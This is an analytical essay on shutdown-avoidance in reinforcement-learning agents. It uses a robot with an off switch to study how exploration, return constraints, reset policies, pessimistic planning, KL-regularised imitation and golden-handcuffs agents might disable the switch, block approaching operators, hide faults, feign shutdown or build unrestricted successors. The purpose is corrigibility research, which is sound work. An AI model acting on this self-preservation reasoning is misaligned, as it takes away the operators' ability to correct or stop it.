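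The event is the agent's destruction. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem holds whether it means that all later rewards are 0, that later observations no longer depend on the agent's actions, or something else. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent "incapacitated". A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, but a person or an autopilot that can't do so has also lost most of its ordinary abilities.

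### Two events in the robot example

The theorem applies both to the robot entering the off state and to the robot disabling its off switch. If 1 is the largest possible reward, disabling the switch leads to a kind of heaven, because the robot then earns 1 in every step for ever. To satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, we therefore assume that rewards can go up to 2, so that an endless stream of 1s has a rescaled value of 0.5. (Inq and the two other agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything even without the No Heaven Assumption.) We also assume that the operators never use the switch, so by the calculations in the last section, the robot has nothing to gain by disabling it.

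While the robot is at work with an intact switch, it can disable the switch or switch itself off. If it stayed in this situation for ever, it would have to take both actions infinitely often, but taking either one once ends the situation. So with probability 1, the robot eventually disables the switch, switches itself off, or loses the opportunity to do either, for instance by taking the shortcut into the pit. Once it has either disabled the switch or reached the off state, it can no longer do the other.

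Earlier, the robot had a reason to disable the switch only if the risk of shutdown was above about 1.2% per step. Here it may disable the switch even though the risk is zero. Operators can't prevent this by promising not to use the switch, because the robot isn't acting to avoid shutdown.

The theorem gives no time limit. If the robot tries disabling the switch with probability $1/(N+t)$ at step $t$, the chance that it has not yet done so after $T$ steps is $N/(N+T)$. This tends to 0 for every $N$, but it takes $N$ steps to fall to one half, which is a trillion steps if $N$ is a trillion. If the probability fell faster and was $1/t^2$ from the second step on, the robot would have an even chance of never trying to disable the switch, but it would no longer be asymptotically optimal.

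The theorem also doesn't specify who makes an event inaccessible. Disabling the switch may become inaccessible because the robot is already off, or because the operators have moved the switch out of the robot's reach. The off state may become inaccessible because the robot has disabled the switch, or because the operators have removed the robot's command to switch itself off and decided never to use their own. In that last case, the switch still works and the operators remain in control.

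Operators who want the switch to survive a thorough explorer should therefore keep it out of the robot's reach, which is hard to do. A locked door isn't enough if some recurring course of action opens it one time in a million, because the robot will repeat that course until the door opens. The condition is slightly easier to meet for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because the corresponding theorem covers only opportunities that take up a positive share of all steps in the long run. If the operators open the switch's housing for maintenance only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal robot may leave the switch alone for ever, but a strongly optimal one may not.

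### Exploring only while it seems worthwhile

These conclusions need not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected reward given its current beliefs, explores only when it expects to benefit. Cohen and colleagues show with an example that such an agent may sensibly stop exploring. The agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It starts with a probability of 1/2 that the uncertain action never gives a reward of 1, 1/4 that it does so from the first step, and the remaining 1/4 spread over later steps.

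With a discount factor of 0.9 and values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, never trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start, and giving up if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the action again at step 100 and gets 0. It now gives a probability of 102/103 to the possibility that the action never pays. One more attempt is worth at most

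$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so it stops. It may be wrong, since the action could start paying at step 101, and this possible error is what disqualifies it from asymptotic optimality. AIXI may stop exploring in the same way, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in view of their theorem. Their own proposal is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

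A Bayes-optimal robot that knows its operators never use the off switch will not disable it just to explore. But if the operators do use it, the reward calculation from the last section applies, and a 5% risk of shutdown per step is enough to make the robot disable the switch.

Many practical agents explore because their designers add a bonus for unfamiliar observations, and this bonus can make interruption undesirable to the agent. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites a study of curiosity-driven agents in video games that avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar. A quick restart removes most of the loss for the reward-maximising robot, but these agents would still lose the novelty of what they were exploring.

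An agent that values only what it learns also has a reason to stay on. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) considers an agent with a limited number of steps to learn how its environment responds to its actions. Absorbing states restrict the agent's control, so it has to plan ahead and avoid certain states at certain times. A robot stops learning when it is switched off, so it loses most of what it could have learned if this happens early in the run and nothing if it happens at the last step.

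### Keeping a way back

The other approach restricts exploration so that the agent can always recover. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent can recover without such restrictions if, from every state, it can reach the states among which the best policy moves. Destruction and permanent shutdown both violate this condition.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a constraint for environments where the condition fails. They compare a sensible explorer to a skier who stays out of valleys that have no lift back up. The agent has a home state $s_0$, and at some time $T$ its operators may recall it. In the case of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, they might do so because fuel is running low. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

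$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big] \ge \delta$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent later reaches home and 0 otherwise. The outermost average is over $\beta$, the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The agent must have at least a $\delta$ chance of getting home after a recall.

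The return policy has to be a single plan that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent is sure that one of two routes leads back, but considers them equally likely and can't tell which is right. Setting out would be unsafe, even though in each possible world some policy would bring it home.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions can't replace the constraint. In one example, a policy that uses a risky action once and then moves on is safe at level 0.8, while another that begins with the same action always ends in a sink. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Their algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition that is easy to compute. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration that this return policy can make safe.

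Avoiding damage and being able to return are separate requirements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests both on a simulated rover near a crater. A rover that avoided dangerous terrain but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A rover that considered only the way back was unsafe, because every state was reachable in its model. The method that required both explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. The off state causes no damage from the operators' point of view, but it fails the second requirement because the agent can't return from it, just as it can't return from a pit.

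The helicopter's recall is also a way to stop an agent, but it creates no conflict because the helicopter stays on and flies home. The robot's off switch is different because the robot cannot carry out any return policy once it is off.

### The robot under a 90% return constraint

In this example, the robot's home is its workplace, whatever the condition of the switch, and the robot must have at least a 90% chance of returning there. The robot is already home when it is at work and can never return once it is off, so if it carries on, its chance of return is the chance that the operators haven't yet switched it off. This is $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ for a recall after two steps, which meets the constraint, but $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$ for a recall after three, which doesn't.

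If the robot disables the switch at once, its chance of return is 1 however late the recall comes. If it carries on for two steps and then disables the switch, the chance is 0.9025, which still meets the constraint. Carrying on for three steps fails. The designers added the constraint to protect the robot from the pit, but every plan that meets it for a recall after three or more steps disables the off switch by the third step.

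Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the recall comes at a random time, with a probability of $1-\gamma$ in each step. For the robot this is 0.1, and carrying on gives a chance of return of

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.95} \approx 0.69$$

which fails by a wide margin. This number is exactly a tenth of 6.90, the value of carrying on, because both quantities count the discounted steps in which the robot is still at work. The constraint therefore treats shutdown as a loss in the same way as the reward does.

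The constraint makes the conflict worse in one respect. Without it, the operators could make the robot leave the switch alone by giving the off state a reward of between about 0.68 and 1.17 per step. With it, this no longer works, because the constraint counts returns and ignores rewards. If the off state gave a reward of 1 per step, the robot would earn the most by carrying on and leaving the switch alone, but the constraint would still require it to disable the switch.

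If the operators restart the robot with any positive probability per step, it eventually gets home with probability 1, so carrying on satisfies the constraint. The reward-maximising robot needed a restart probability of at least about 0.34 per step because delay reduced its reward, but the constraint sets no limit on how long the return takes. If the operators replace the robot's goal instead of switching it off, this violates the constraint only if the modified robot wouldn't come home when recalled.

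### Resets that the agent learns

Exact planning of this kind works only in small environments. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to larger ones using deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks. The agent alternates between learning a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns it to a starting state so that it can try again. Before taking an action chosen by the forward policy, the agent estimates the reset policy's expected reward afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this expected reward is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the expected reward is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and switches to the reset policy. The paper calls this an early abort.

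Early in training, the reset policy's estimates may be wrong and the agent may still get stuck. After a set number of failed resets, a person puts the agent back at the start, which is called a "hard reset". In a small gridworld, an agent with a threshold of 0.4 needed 78% fewer hard resets than one with a threshold of 0, without taking more steps to solve the task. In a simulation of a running robot near a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

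In the robot example, suppose a reset succeeds if the robot is at work in the next step. Carrying on has a reset probability of 0.95 each time. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot can carry on indefinitely, although its chance of still being on after 20 steps is only 0.36. This happens because the method checks one action at a time and doesn't add up the risk. With a threshold of 0.96, the agent aborts at the first step and the reset policy takes over. If that policy has learned what disabling the switch does, it will disable the switch.

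Another gridworld in the same paper shows how a reset policy can obstruct a task that ends in an absorbing state. The agent could complete its task at either of two goals, one absorbing and one not. Both gave the same task reward, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the absorbing one. By the same logic, if the robot's task were to deliver a parcel and then switch itself off, a reset policy would block the last step.

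*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests how such methods cope in simulated tasks as the irreversible region grows, with its extent set by a single number, $\rho$. In one task, a moving point has to pass a sink whose pull is stronger than the point's motor. As $\rho$ increased, more of the agents that had to learn without outside resets ended up in the sink, including those trained with Leave No Trace. Agents that the experimenters returned to the start after each attempt kept learning. When Shaik and Venkataraman weakened the pull enough for agents to escape and changed nothing else, none of these methods left the agent trapped, which showed that irreversibility had caused the failures rather than the difficulty of the route.

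They also tried a "shield" that estimates the chance of return before each action and overrides the agent when that chance is too low. The shield reduced the share of runs that ended in the sink from 63% to 0% at $\rho = 0.25$ and from 85% to 21% at 0.5, but it made almost no difference at 0.75. A shield with perfect information kept the agent out of the sink at every setting, but at 0.75 and above the agent never reached its goal.

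None of these tasks includes an operator with an off switch. People appear only as rescuers who reset the agent to the start. But a permanent shutdown would count as a trap, because a trap is any state from which no sequence of actions leads back to the starting states. In one task, a four-legged robot overloads its motors, which locks its joints for good, and it can't stand up again. A test of recoverability would give the same label to a healthy robot that its operators had switched off.

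Some recent methods recognise irreversible states without being told what they look like. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* does this by encoding how an agent behaves in a state instead of the state itself. A robot that is off and a robot that is stuck both do nothing, so such a method would presumably treat them alike. In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent tries to avoid irreversible states and asks for human help when it enters one anyway.

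### When an interruption counts as the end

Whether a trained agent avoids an interruption depends strongly on how its designers model what happens afterwards. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to walk or run, and returned them to the start whenever they were about to fall or had flipped over. The episodic version of the task counted rewards only up to the reset. The continuing version treated the reset as an ordinary transition with a penalty of 10, and counted later rewards too.

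A humanoid robot trained with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, needed an average of 1.4 resets in 10,000 steps when trained in the episodic version and 163.5 when trained in the continuing version. It earned more reward in the continuing version because it moved more aggressively, even though it fell more often. The difference went in the same direction for most, but not all, of the robots and algorithms.

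Raising the penalty for each reset from 1 to 100 also cut the humanoid's resets from about 215 to about two, while its reward apart from the penalty stayed almost the same. A designer can thus teach an agent to avoid an interruption almost completely, or to accept it as routine, by changing the penalty and whether anything comes after the interruption. These robots caused their own resets by falling, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have interfered with a person who reset them.

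Wan and colleagues also found that interruptions can help an agent learn. They added random resets to tasks that had none, with a probability of between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. The agent could neither cause nor prevent them. The resets generally led to better policies, partly because they moved the agent out of poor situations that it had failed to escape by exploring.

### Leaving authorised shutdown out of the constraint

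One way to exempt authorised shutdown from the 90% constraint is to count it as a successful return, but the robot could then help itself meet the constraint by getting switched off. Suppose the shortcut leads to the pit with probability 0.2, so the robot has only a 0.8 chance of returning if it takes it. If the robot could first provoke its operators into switching it off with probability 0.6, and took the shortcut only if they didn't, its probability of a successful return would be counted as 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The plan would meet the constraint, although the shortcut is as dangerous as before.

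It is safer to calculate the chance of return as if the operators never used the switch. The robot then gains nothing by provoking them, and the shortcut still fails the constraint because its chance of return is 0.8. Carrying on and disabling the switch both have a chance of return of 1, so the constraint now allows both for any recall time, and the robot chooses between them by reward. Disabling the switch is worth 9 and carrying on is worth 6.90, so the robot disables the switch as before.

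To prevent this, the designers would also have to change the definition of home, so that the robot has returned only if it is at work and its switch is intact. After disabling the switch, the robot can never get back to such a state. For a recall after three steps, the four combinations give these results:

| Home state | Authorised shutdown | Carry on | Disable the switch | What the robot does |
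|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work, switch in any condition | Counts as a failure | 0.857 | 1 | Disables the switch |
| At work, switch in any condition | Left out | 1 | 1 | Disables the switch, for the reward |
| At work, switch intact | Counts as a failure | 0.857 | 0 | Has no permitted plan |
| At work, switch intact | Left out | 1 | 0 | Carries on |

Only the last combination protects the robot from the pit and leaves the switch alone.

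A penalty can have a similar effect to the stricter definition of home. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates for each state and action the chance $\Phi$ that the agent gets back to the same state within a set number of steps, and subtracts $\lambda(1-\Phi)$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the robot's description of its state includes the condition of the switch, disabling the switch has a $\Phi$ of 0 and incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$. Carrying on has a $\Phi$ of 0.95, if a robot that is still at work in the next step counts as having returned, and incurs a penalty of $0.05\lambda$ per step. By this calculation, the robot leaves the switch alone when $\lambda$ is above about 3.2.

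But the robot would have to know this in advance. Sorstkins and colleagues' agent learns $\Phi$ from its own attempts, and a robot that learns from experience that it can't restore a disabled switch has already disabled it. The designers could start with a low estimate for actions the robot hasn't tried, so that the penalty applies from the beginning. The method also has a rollback step that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move, and removing parts of the method one at a time showed that most of the improvement came from this step. Rollback works in the simple simulated problems they tested it on, but a physical robot can't undo cutting a wire.

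With either the constraint or the penalty, the designers have to specify two things that the original example left out. The first is which shutdowns are authorised. A robot whose battery fails on the shortcut stops moving, just like one its operators switched off, so its model has to record the cause as well as the result. If the definition of an authorised shutdown is too broad, the robot will ignore some real accidents, and if it is too narrow, the robot will treat some legitimate shutdowns as accidents, such as one triggered by a remote command that the operators added after the designers wrote the definition.

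The designers also have to define an intact switch. The operators can use the switch only if its wiring works, they can reach it, and they know when something is wrong. If the definition covers only the wiring, a robot that leaves the switch untouched but locks the door to the room still satisfies it.

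## Does planning for the worst case make an agent resist shutdown?

Both the return constraint and the undo penalty depend on the designers' definitions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the view that nobody can define every bad outcome in a complex environment. Their agent doesn't need such definitions because it plans for the worst case among the world-models it still finds plausible. As a result, it avoids almost anything that has never happened before. In most deployments, it would therefore avoid disabling the off switch, but it would also avoid being shut down.

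Cohen and Hutter trace worst-case planning to a 1994 method by Heger that maximises the worst possible return. They also cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Their own agent has an adjustable degree of pessimism.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

A world-model $\nu$ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history and new action. The agent starts with a countable collection of such models, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment $\mu$ is one of them. Each model has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights sum to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

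Next, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps three of them and an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ keeps all four. Write $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ for the models it keeps at step $t$. The agent then follows the policy

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

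For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Values are again rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so disabling the switch in the robot example is worth 0.9 instead of 9.

An agent like this hardly explores, so it would learn little by itself. It therefore has a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor's policy according to a separate set of weights. It calculates the value $X_t$ that this mentor would achieve in this world and compares it with its own worst-case value $Y_t$. The mentor chooses the action if $X_t$ exceeds $Y_t + Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is a random positive number. For example, if $Z_t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and $X_t$ exceeds $Y_t$ by 0.2, there is a 10% chance that the mentor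 chooses.

The agent also asks whenever $Y_t = 0$. In that case every policy has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is in this position at its first step, when any action would be new.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and that the probability of asking tends to 0. For these results they assume that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. The robot example breaks this assumption because the off state gives 0, but changing every reward of 0 in the example to 0.01 would fix this. The proof of their safety theorem doesn't use the assumption.

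### The precedent theorem

The safety theorem is about events, where an event $E$ is any condition on the history so far together with the next action, such as "the robot is now disabling its off switch" or "this action will probably lead the operators to switch the robot off". The designers choose limits on computing time and memory, and the theorem covers every event that some program could check within roughly those limits. They don't have to write the events down, or even think of them.

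Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Over the agent's whole life, the probability that $E$ never happens for the first time through an action the agent chose itself is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $1-\beta$ is the share of its beliefs that the agent may ignore, and $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. A rival model $\mu_E$ matches the true environment until $E$ happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of the rival's prior weight to that of the true environment, so the denominator is the rival's prior weight. The pessimistic agent thus treats every new event as if it might be death, which Martin and colleagues model as a permanent reward of 0.

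The proof has four steps.

1. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions. No evidence can separate them, so the rival's weight stays at $c_E$ times that of the true environment.
2. Misleading observations can lower the weight of the true environment, but the probability that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. If it were higher, a gambler could make an average profit from fair bets.
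3. While the rival's weight is above $1-\beta$, the agent must keep it, because all the other models together weigh less than $\beta$.
4. Any policy whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9999, $c_E$ is 0.01 and $w(\mu)$ is 0.5. The rival's prior weight is then 0.005, and the bound is $1 - 0.0001/0.005 = 0.98$. For the agent to break the precedent, the weight of the true environment would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 or less. With $\beta = 0.99$ the formula gives −1, which is no guarantee. For these values of $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$, the bound is positive only if $\beta$ is above 0.995.

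More complicated events need far more pessimism. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, a $c_E$ of 0.01 means the event must be described in fewer than seven bits. With 30 bits, $c_E$ is about a billionth, and a guarantee of 0.98 requires $\beta$ to be within about one hundred-billionth of 1. Designers can raise $w(\mu)$, but not $c_E$, by letting the mentor act for a while first, since the agent's beliefs at the end of that period become its new prior.

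### Two unprecedented events

Suppose the mentor has shown the robot how to carry on working, nobody has ever disabled the switch, and the robot has never been off. Disabling the switch and switching itself off are then both new events. If $c_E$ is 0.01 for each, the robot causes neither with a probability of at least 0.98. This bound covers both events together, rather than dropping to 0.96, because either guarantee could fail only after the same fall in the weight of the true environment.

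Unlike an ordinary reward maximiser, the pessimistic robot gives disabling the switch a worst-case value of 0 and carries on. Cohen and Hutter show in a corollary that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent as a means to reward, since no policy that causes one has a positive worst-case value. The designers also don't need to define what counts as an intact switch, because cutting the wire, locking the door and misleading the technician are all new events, each with its own $c_E$.

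Pessimism discourages shutdown for the same reason. This is good when it keeps the robot from switching itself off, which Thornley's conditions also rule out. But suppose the robot finds a fault in its own program and expects its operators to switch it off if it reports the fault. It has never made such a report, so the report also has a worst-case value of 0. The robot will keep working without reporting the fault unless the query rule happens to bring in the mentor. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to report damage to its safety measures, and pessimism can discourage it from doing so.

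The theorem also limits only what the robot causes, so it doesn't imply that the robot will accept a shutdown that someone else starts. Suppose an operator is walking down a corridor towards the switch. If the robot has never blocked the corridor, blocking it has a worst-case value of 0, while standing still earns a little reward before the shutdown, so the robot stands still. But if the robot has closed the corridor door a thousand times during its work, that action is familiar. "Closing the door on an approaching operator" is still a new event, but it takes a longer description, so its $c_E$ is smaller and the chosen $\beta$ may not be high enough for the theorem to cover it.

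### After a harmless precedent

The protection weakens once disabling the switch has a history. Suppose the mentor has often disabled it for maintenance, with no effect on rewards, so that every model the robot keeps now agrees that disabling is worth 9. One of these models puts the risk of shutdown at 50% per step instead of 5%. These numbers are again invented for illustration and don't come from Cohen and Hutter. The worst case of carrying on is

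$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.5} \approx 1.82$$

Disabling the switch is therefore better by about 7.2 for the pessimistic robot, but by only 2.1 for a robot certain that the risk is 5%. Because of this difference, if nobody could interrupt, the pessimistic robot would accept up to 16 unrewarded steps to disable the switch, and the certain robot up to three.

To see how the query rule behaves, suppose the 50% model has a weight of 10%, the 5% model has almost all the rest, and the robot expects its mentor to keep working.

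| Robot | Worst case of carrying on | Worst case of disabling | Chance of asking the mentor | What it does unless the mentor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the 5% risk | 6.90 | 9 | No mentor | Disables the switch |
| Pessimistic, no precedent for disabling | 1.82 | 0 | About 23% | Carries on |
| Pessimistic, harmless precedent | 1.82 | 9 | 0 | Disables the switch |

Without a precedent, the robot often asks the mentor, because its own worst case is much lower than what the mentor would probably achieve. With a precedent, it disables the switch without ever asking, because it already expects 0.9 on the rescaled measure and the mentor can't do better than that in either model.

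Raising $\beta$ strengthens the precedent theorem, but it also makes the robot slower to drop models in which the operators are likely to shut it down. Each step without a shutdown roughly halves the odds of the 50% model against the 5% model. With $\beta = 0.95$ the robot drops the 50% model after two steps. With $\beta = 0.9999$ it needs 11, and a robot within reach of the switch would have disabled it long before then.

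Pessimism can also discourage an agent from resisting shutdown. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent that could take over the keyboard on which its operators enter its reward. Under one plausible model, the reward is whatever number someone types. Under another, it depends on whether the operators are satisfied, so taking over the keyboard earns little. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges the takeover by the second. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, but the same argument applies to the robot. If one of its models predicts that operators would respond to a disabled switch by cutting its reward to below about 0.2 per step, the worst-case value of disabling the switch falls below 1.82 and the robot leaves it alone. The robot is uncertain about how the world produces reward, not about which goal is right. It chooses the option with the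 better worst case, which depends on the models it keeps.

### What should count as a precedent?

A precedent for one event may not be a precedent for a similar one. If the operators disable the switch themselves, then "the switch is disabled" has happened before, but "the robot disables the switch" has not. If the mentor disables it by choosing the robot's action, both events have happened. Even then, "the robot disables the switch for a second time" is a new event, and so is "the robot disables the switch outside maintenance hours". Each of these new events has its own rival model, but a longer description and therefore a smaller $c_E$.

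Another corollary covers a mentor who disables the switch only during maintenance. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1 and a program can work out within the limits which actions the mentor would never take in a given situation, the agent probably never takes them either. The robot would then leave the switch alone outside maintenance hours. But if the mentor disables it at other times, even occasionally, the corollary no longer applies, and the robot may disable it more often than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses the better action more than half the time.

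Operators can also create precedents for shutdown by regularly switching the robot off and restarting it. If every model the robot keeps then predicts a restart with probability 0.5 per step, the worst-case value of carrying on under a 50% shutdown risk rises from 1.82 to 5.5. That is still less than 9, so the operators must still avoid giving the robot harmless precedents for disabling the switch.

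The robot learns only while it is on, so it cannot learn from any precedent that a permanent shutdown is harmless. Over a long life, precedents can therefore make it less wary of disabling the switch but not of being off for good.

### Agents that could actually run

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent with a rich collection of models. It would have to evaluate a huge number of programs against its whole history. Planning is just as demanding, because Cohen and Hutter's algorithm considers every possible sequence of events up to a horizon. For the robot, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with three actions and only two possible percepts, there are more than $10^{34}$ sequences. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the models are very simple, and they hope it will inspire approximations. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian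 inference and have their agent ask for help instead.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that developers already use on language models. Developers train a system to maximise reward but limit how far it may stray from a second system that imitates trusted people, usually measuring the distance by KL divergence. If the imitator assigns an action probability $q$, an agent that is certain to take that action adds $\ln(1/q)$ to the divergence. A limit of 10 therefore allows the agent to take an action to which the imitator assigns a probability of only 1 in 22,000.

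However, a careful imitator can't rule out much in a new situation. It has to give some weight to the hypothesis that the people it imitates will behave as before until some new event $E$ and maximise reward from then on. This hypothesis has the same form as the rival model in the precedent theorem, but that model keeps the pessimistic agent away from new events, whereas this one could lead the imitator to start maximising reward after one. Cohen and colleagues also prove that simple new events keep turning up, however long the imitator has been learning. A robot trained in this way might therefore disable its switch after a new event, even if none of the people it learned from would ever have done so.

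They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. With an allowance of 20 for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the allowance it used went on the first few silences, after which the imitator predicted more silence. The experiment showed how small an allowance an agent needs to move an imitator towards simple behaviour that real teachers would hardly ever show, though the outcome was harmless and the experiment did not involve shutdown.

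Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If even one plausible model rules out disabling the switch, the imitator gives that action probability 0, and no finite allowance is enough to permit it. This pessimism is about what people would do, not what will happen to the agent, so it doesn't exaggerate the risk of shutdown as the 50% model does. But how to approximate it is an open question. Using several models in place of the full set may help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

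*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) also separates pessimism from reward. It uses the worst case among plausible theories to bound the probability that an action causes harm. A guard built on this bound could reject disabling the switch as harmful without treating shutdown as harmful. But the designers would have to define the harm, which Cohen and Hutter wanted to avoid.

### Golden handcuffs

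The most direct successor comes from Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent averages over its models instead of taking the worst one. Once it has become used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to the possibility that all later rewards are $-L$, its value is at most

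$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

Whenever its value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes it before a mentor has. This guarantee is certain and doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. It also extends beyond the first occurrence. The agent can cause an event for the $n$th time only if

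$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. If the right-hand side is 100, mentors have to cause the first nine occurrences, so one or two maintenance sessions would not free the robot to disable its switch.

After enough sessions the conflict returns. Some of the agent's models stop making predictions, as with AIXI, and the severity of the conflict depends on what reward is assumed from then on. Ebtekar and Cohen choose 0 but expect their results to hold for any value from $-L$ to 1. Suppose the robot's models stop making predictions at shutdown, and disabling the switch has become familiar. With a default of 0, carrying on is worth 0.69 on the rescaled measure and disabling the switch is worth 0.9, as for an ordinary reward maximiser. With a default of −999, which corresponds to a version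 of the cautious rule that Wyeth and Hutter study, carrying on is worth about −309. With a default of 1, carrying on is worth 1, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their golden handcuffs agent with one that plans as if its shutdown button will never work. The second agent has no reason to spend resources protecting the button. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent if the button failed, it may "play dead" when someone presses the button, and may then try to gain power so that it no longer has to pretend. The golden handcuffs agent similarly plans as if no mentor will take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own loss of confidence triggers the takeover, after which the mentor can redirect it or shut it down.

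The agent is not computable, although Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that developers might adapt existing machine-learning methods to approximate it. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't achieve anything new unless its mentors can achieve it first. And it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over the original or shuts it down may then be unable to stop the successor.

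## Does asking a human before risky actions remove the conflict?

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor when its own worst-case estimate is poor. Other agents rely on the mentor more, asking which actions are safe before they try any. A robot like this could learn where the pit is without falling in. How it would treat the off switch depends on which actions the mentor takes and how the robot uses what it learns from them.

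### Learning about traps from a mentor

Kosoy's algorithm starts from a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves in it. All of them share one reward function, which the agent knows. The agent starts by giving every hypothesis the same probability and dividing time into intervals. It then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
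2. In each step, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis.
3. If the mentor would never take this action under some hypothesis that is still in play, the agent delegates the step. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, after a delegation, on the mentor's choice as well.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If it drops the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates when there are none.

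In the example with no safe first move, the agent only has to delegate once. It has a hypothesis for each of the two environments, and the mentor avoids the trap in both. Whichever action the agent prefers, the mentor would never take it under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The mentor's choice then rules out one of the hypotheses.

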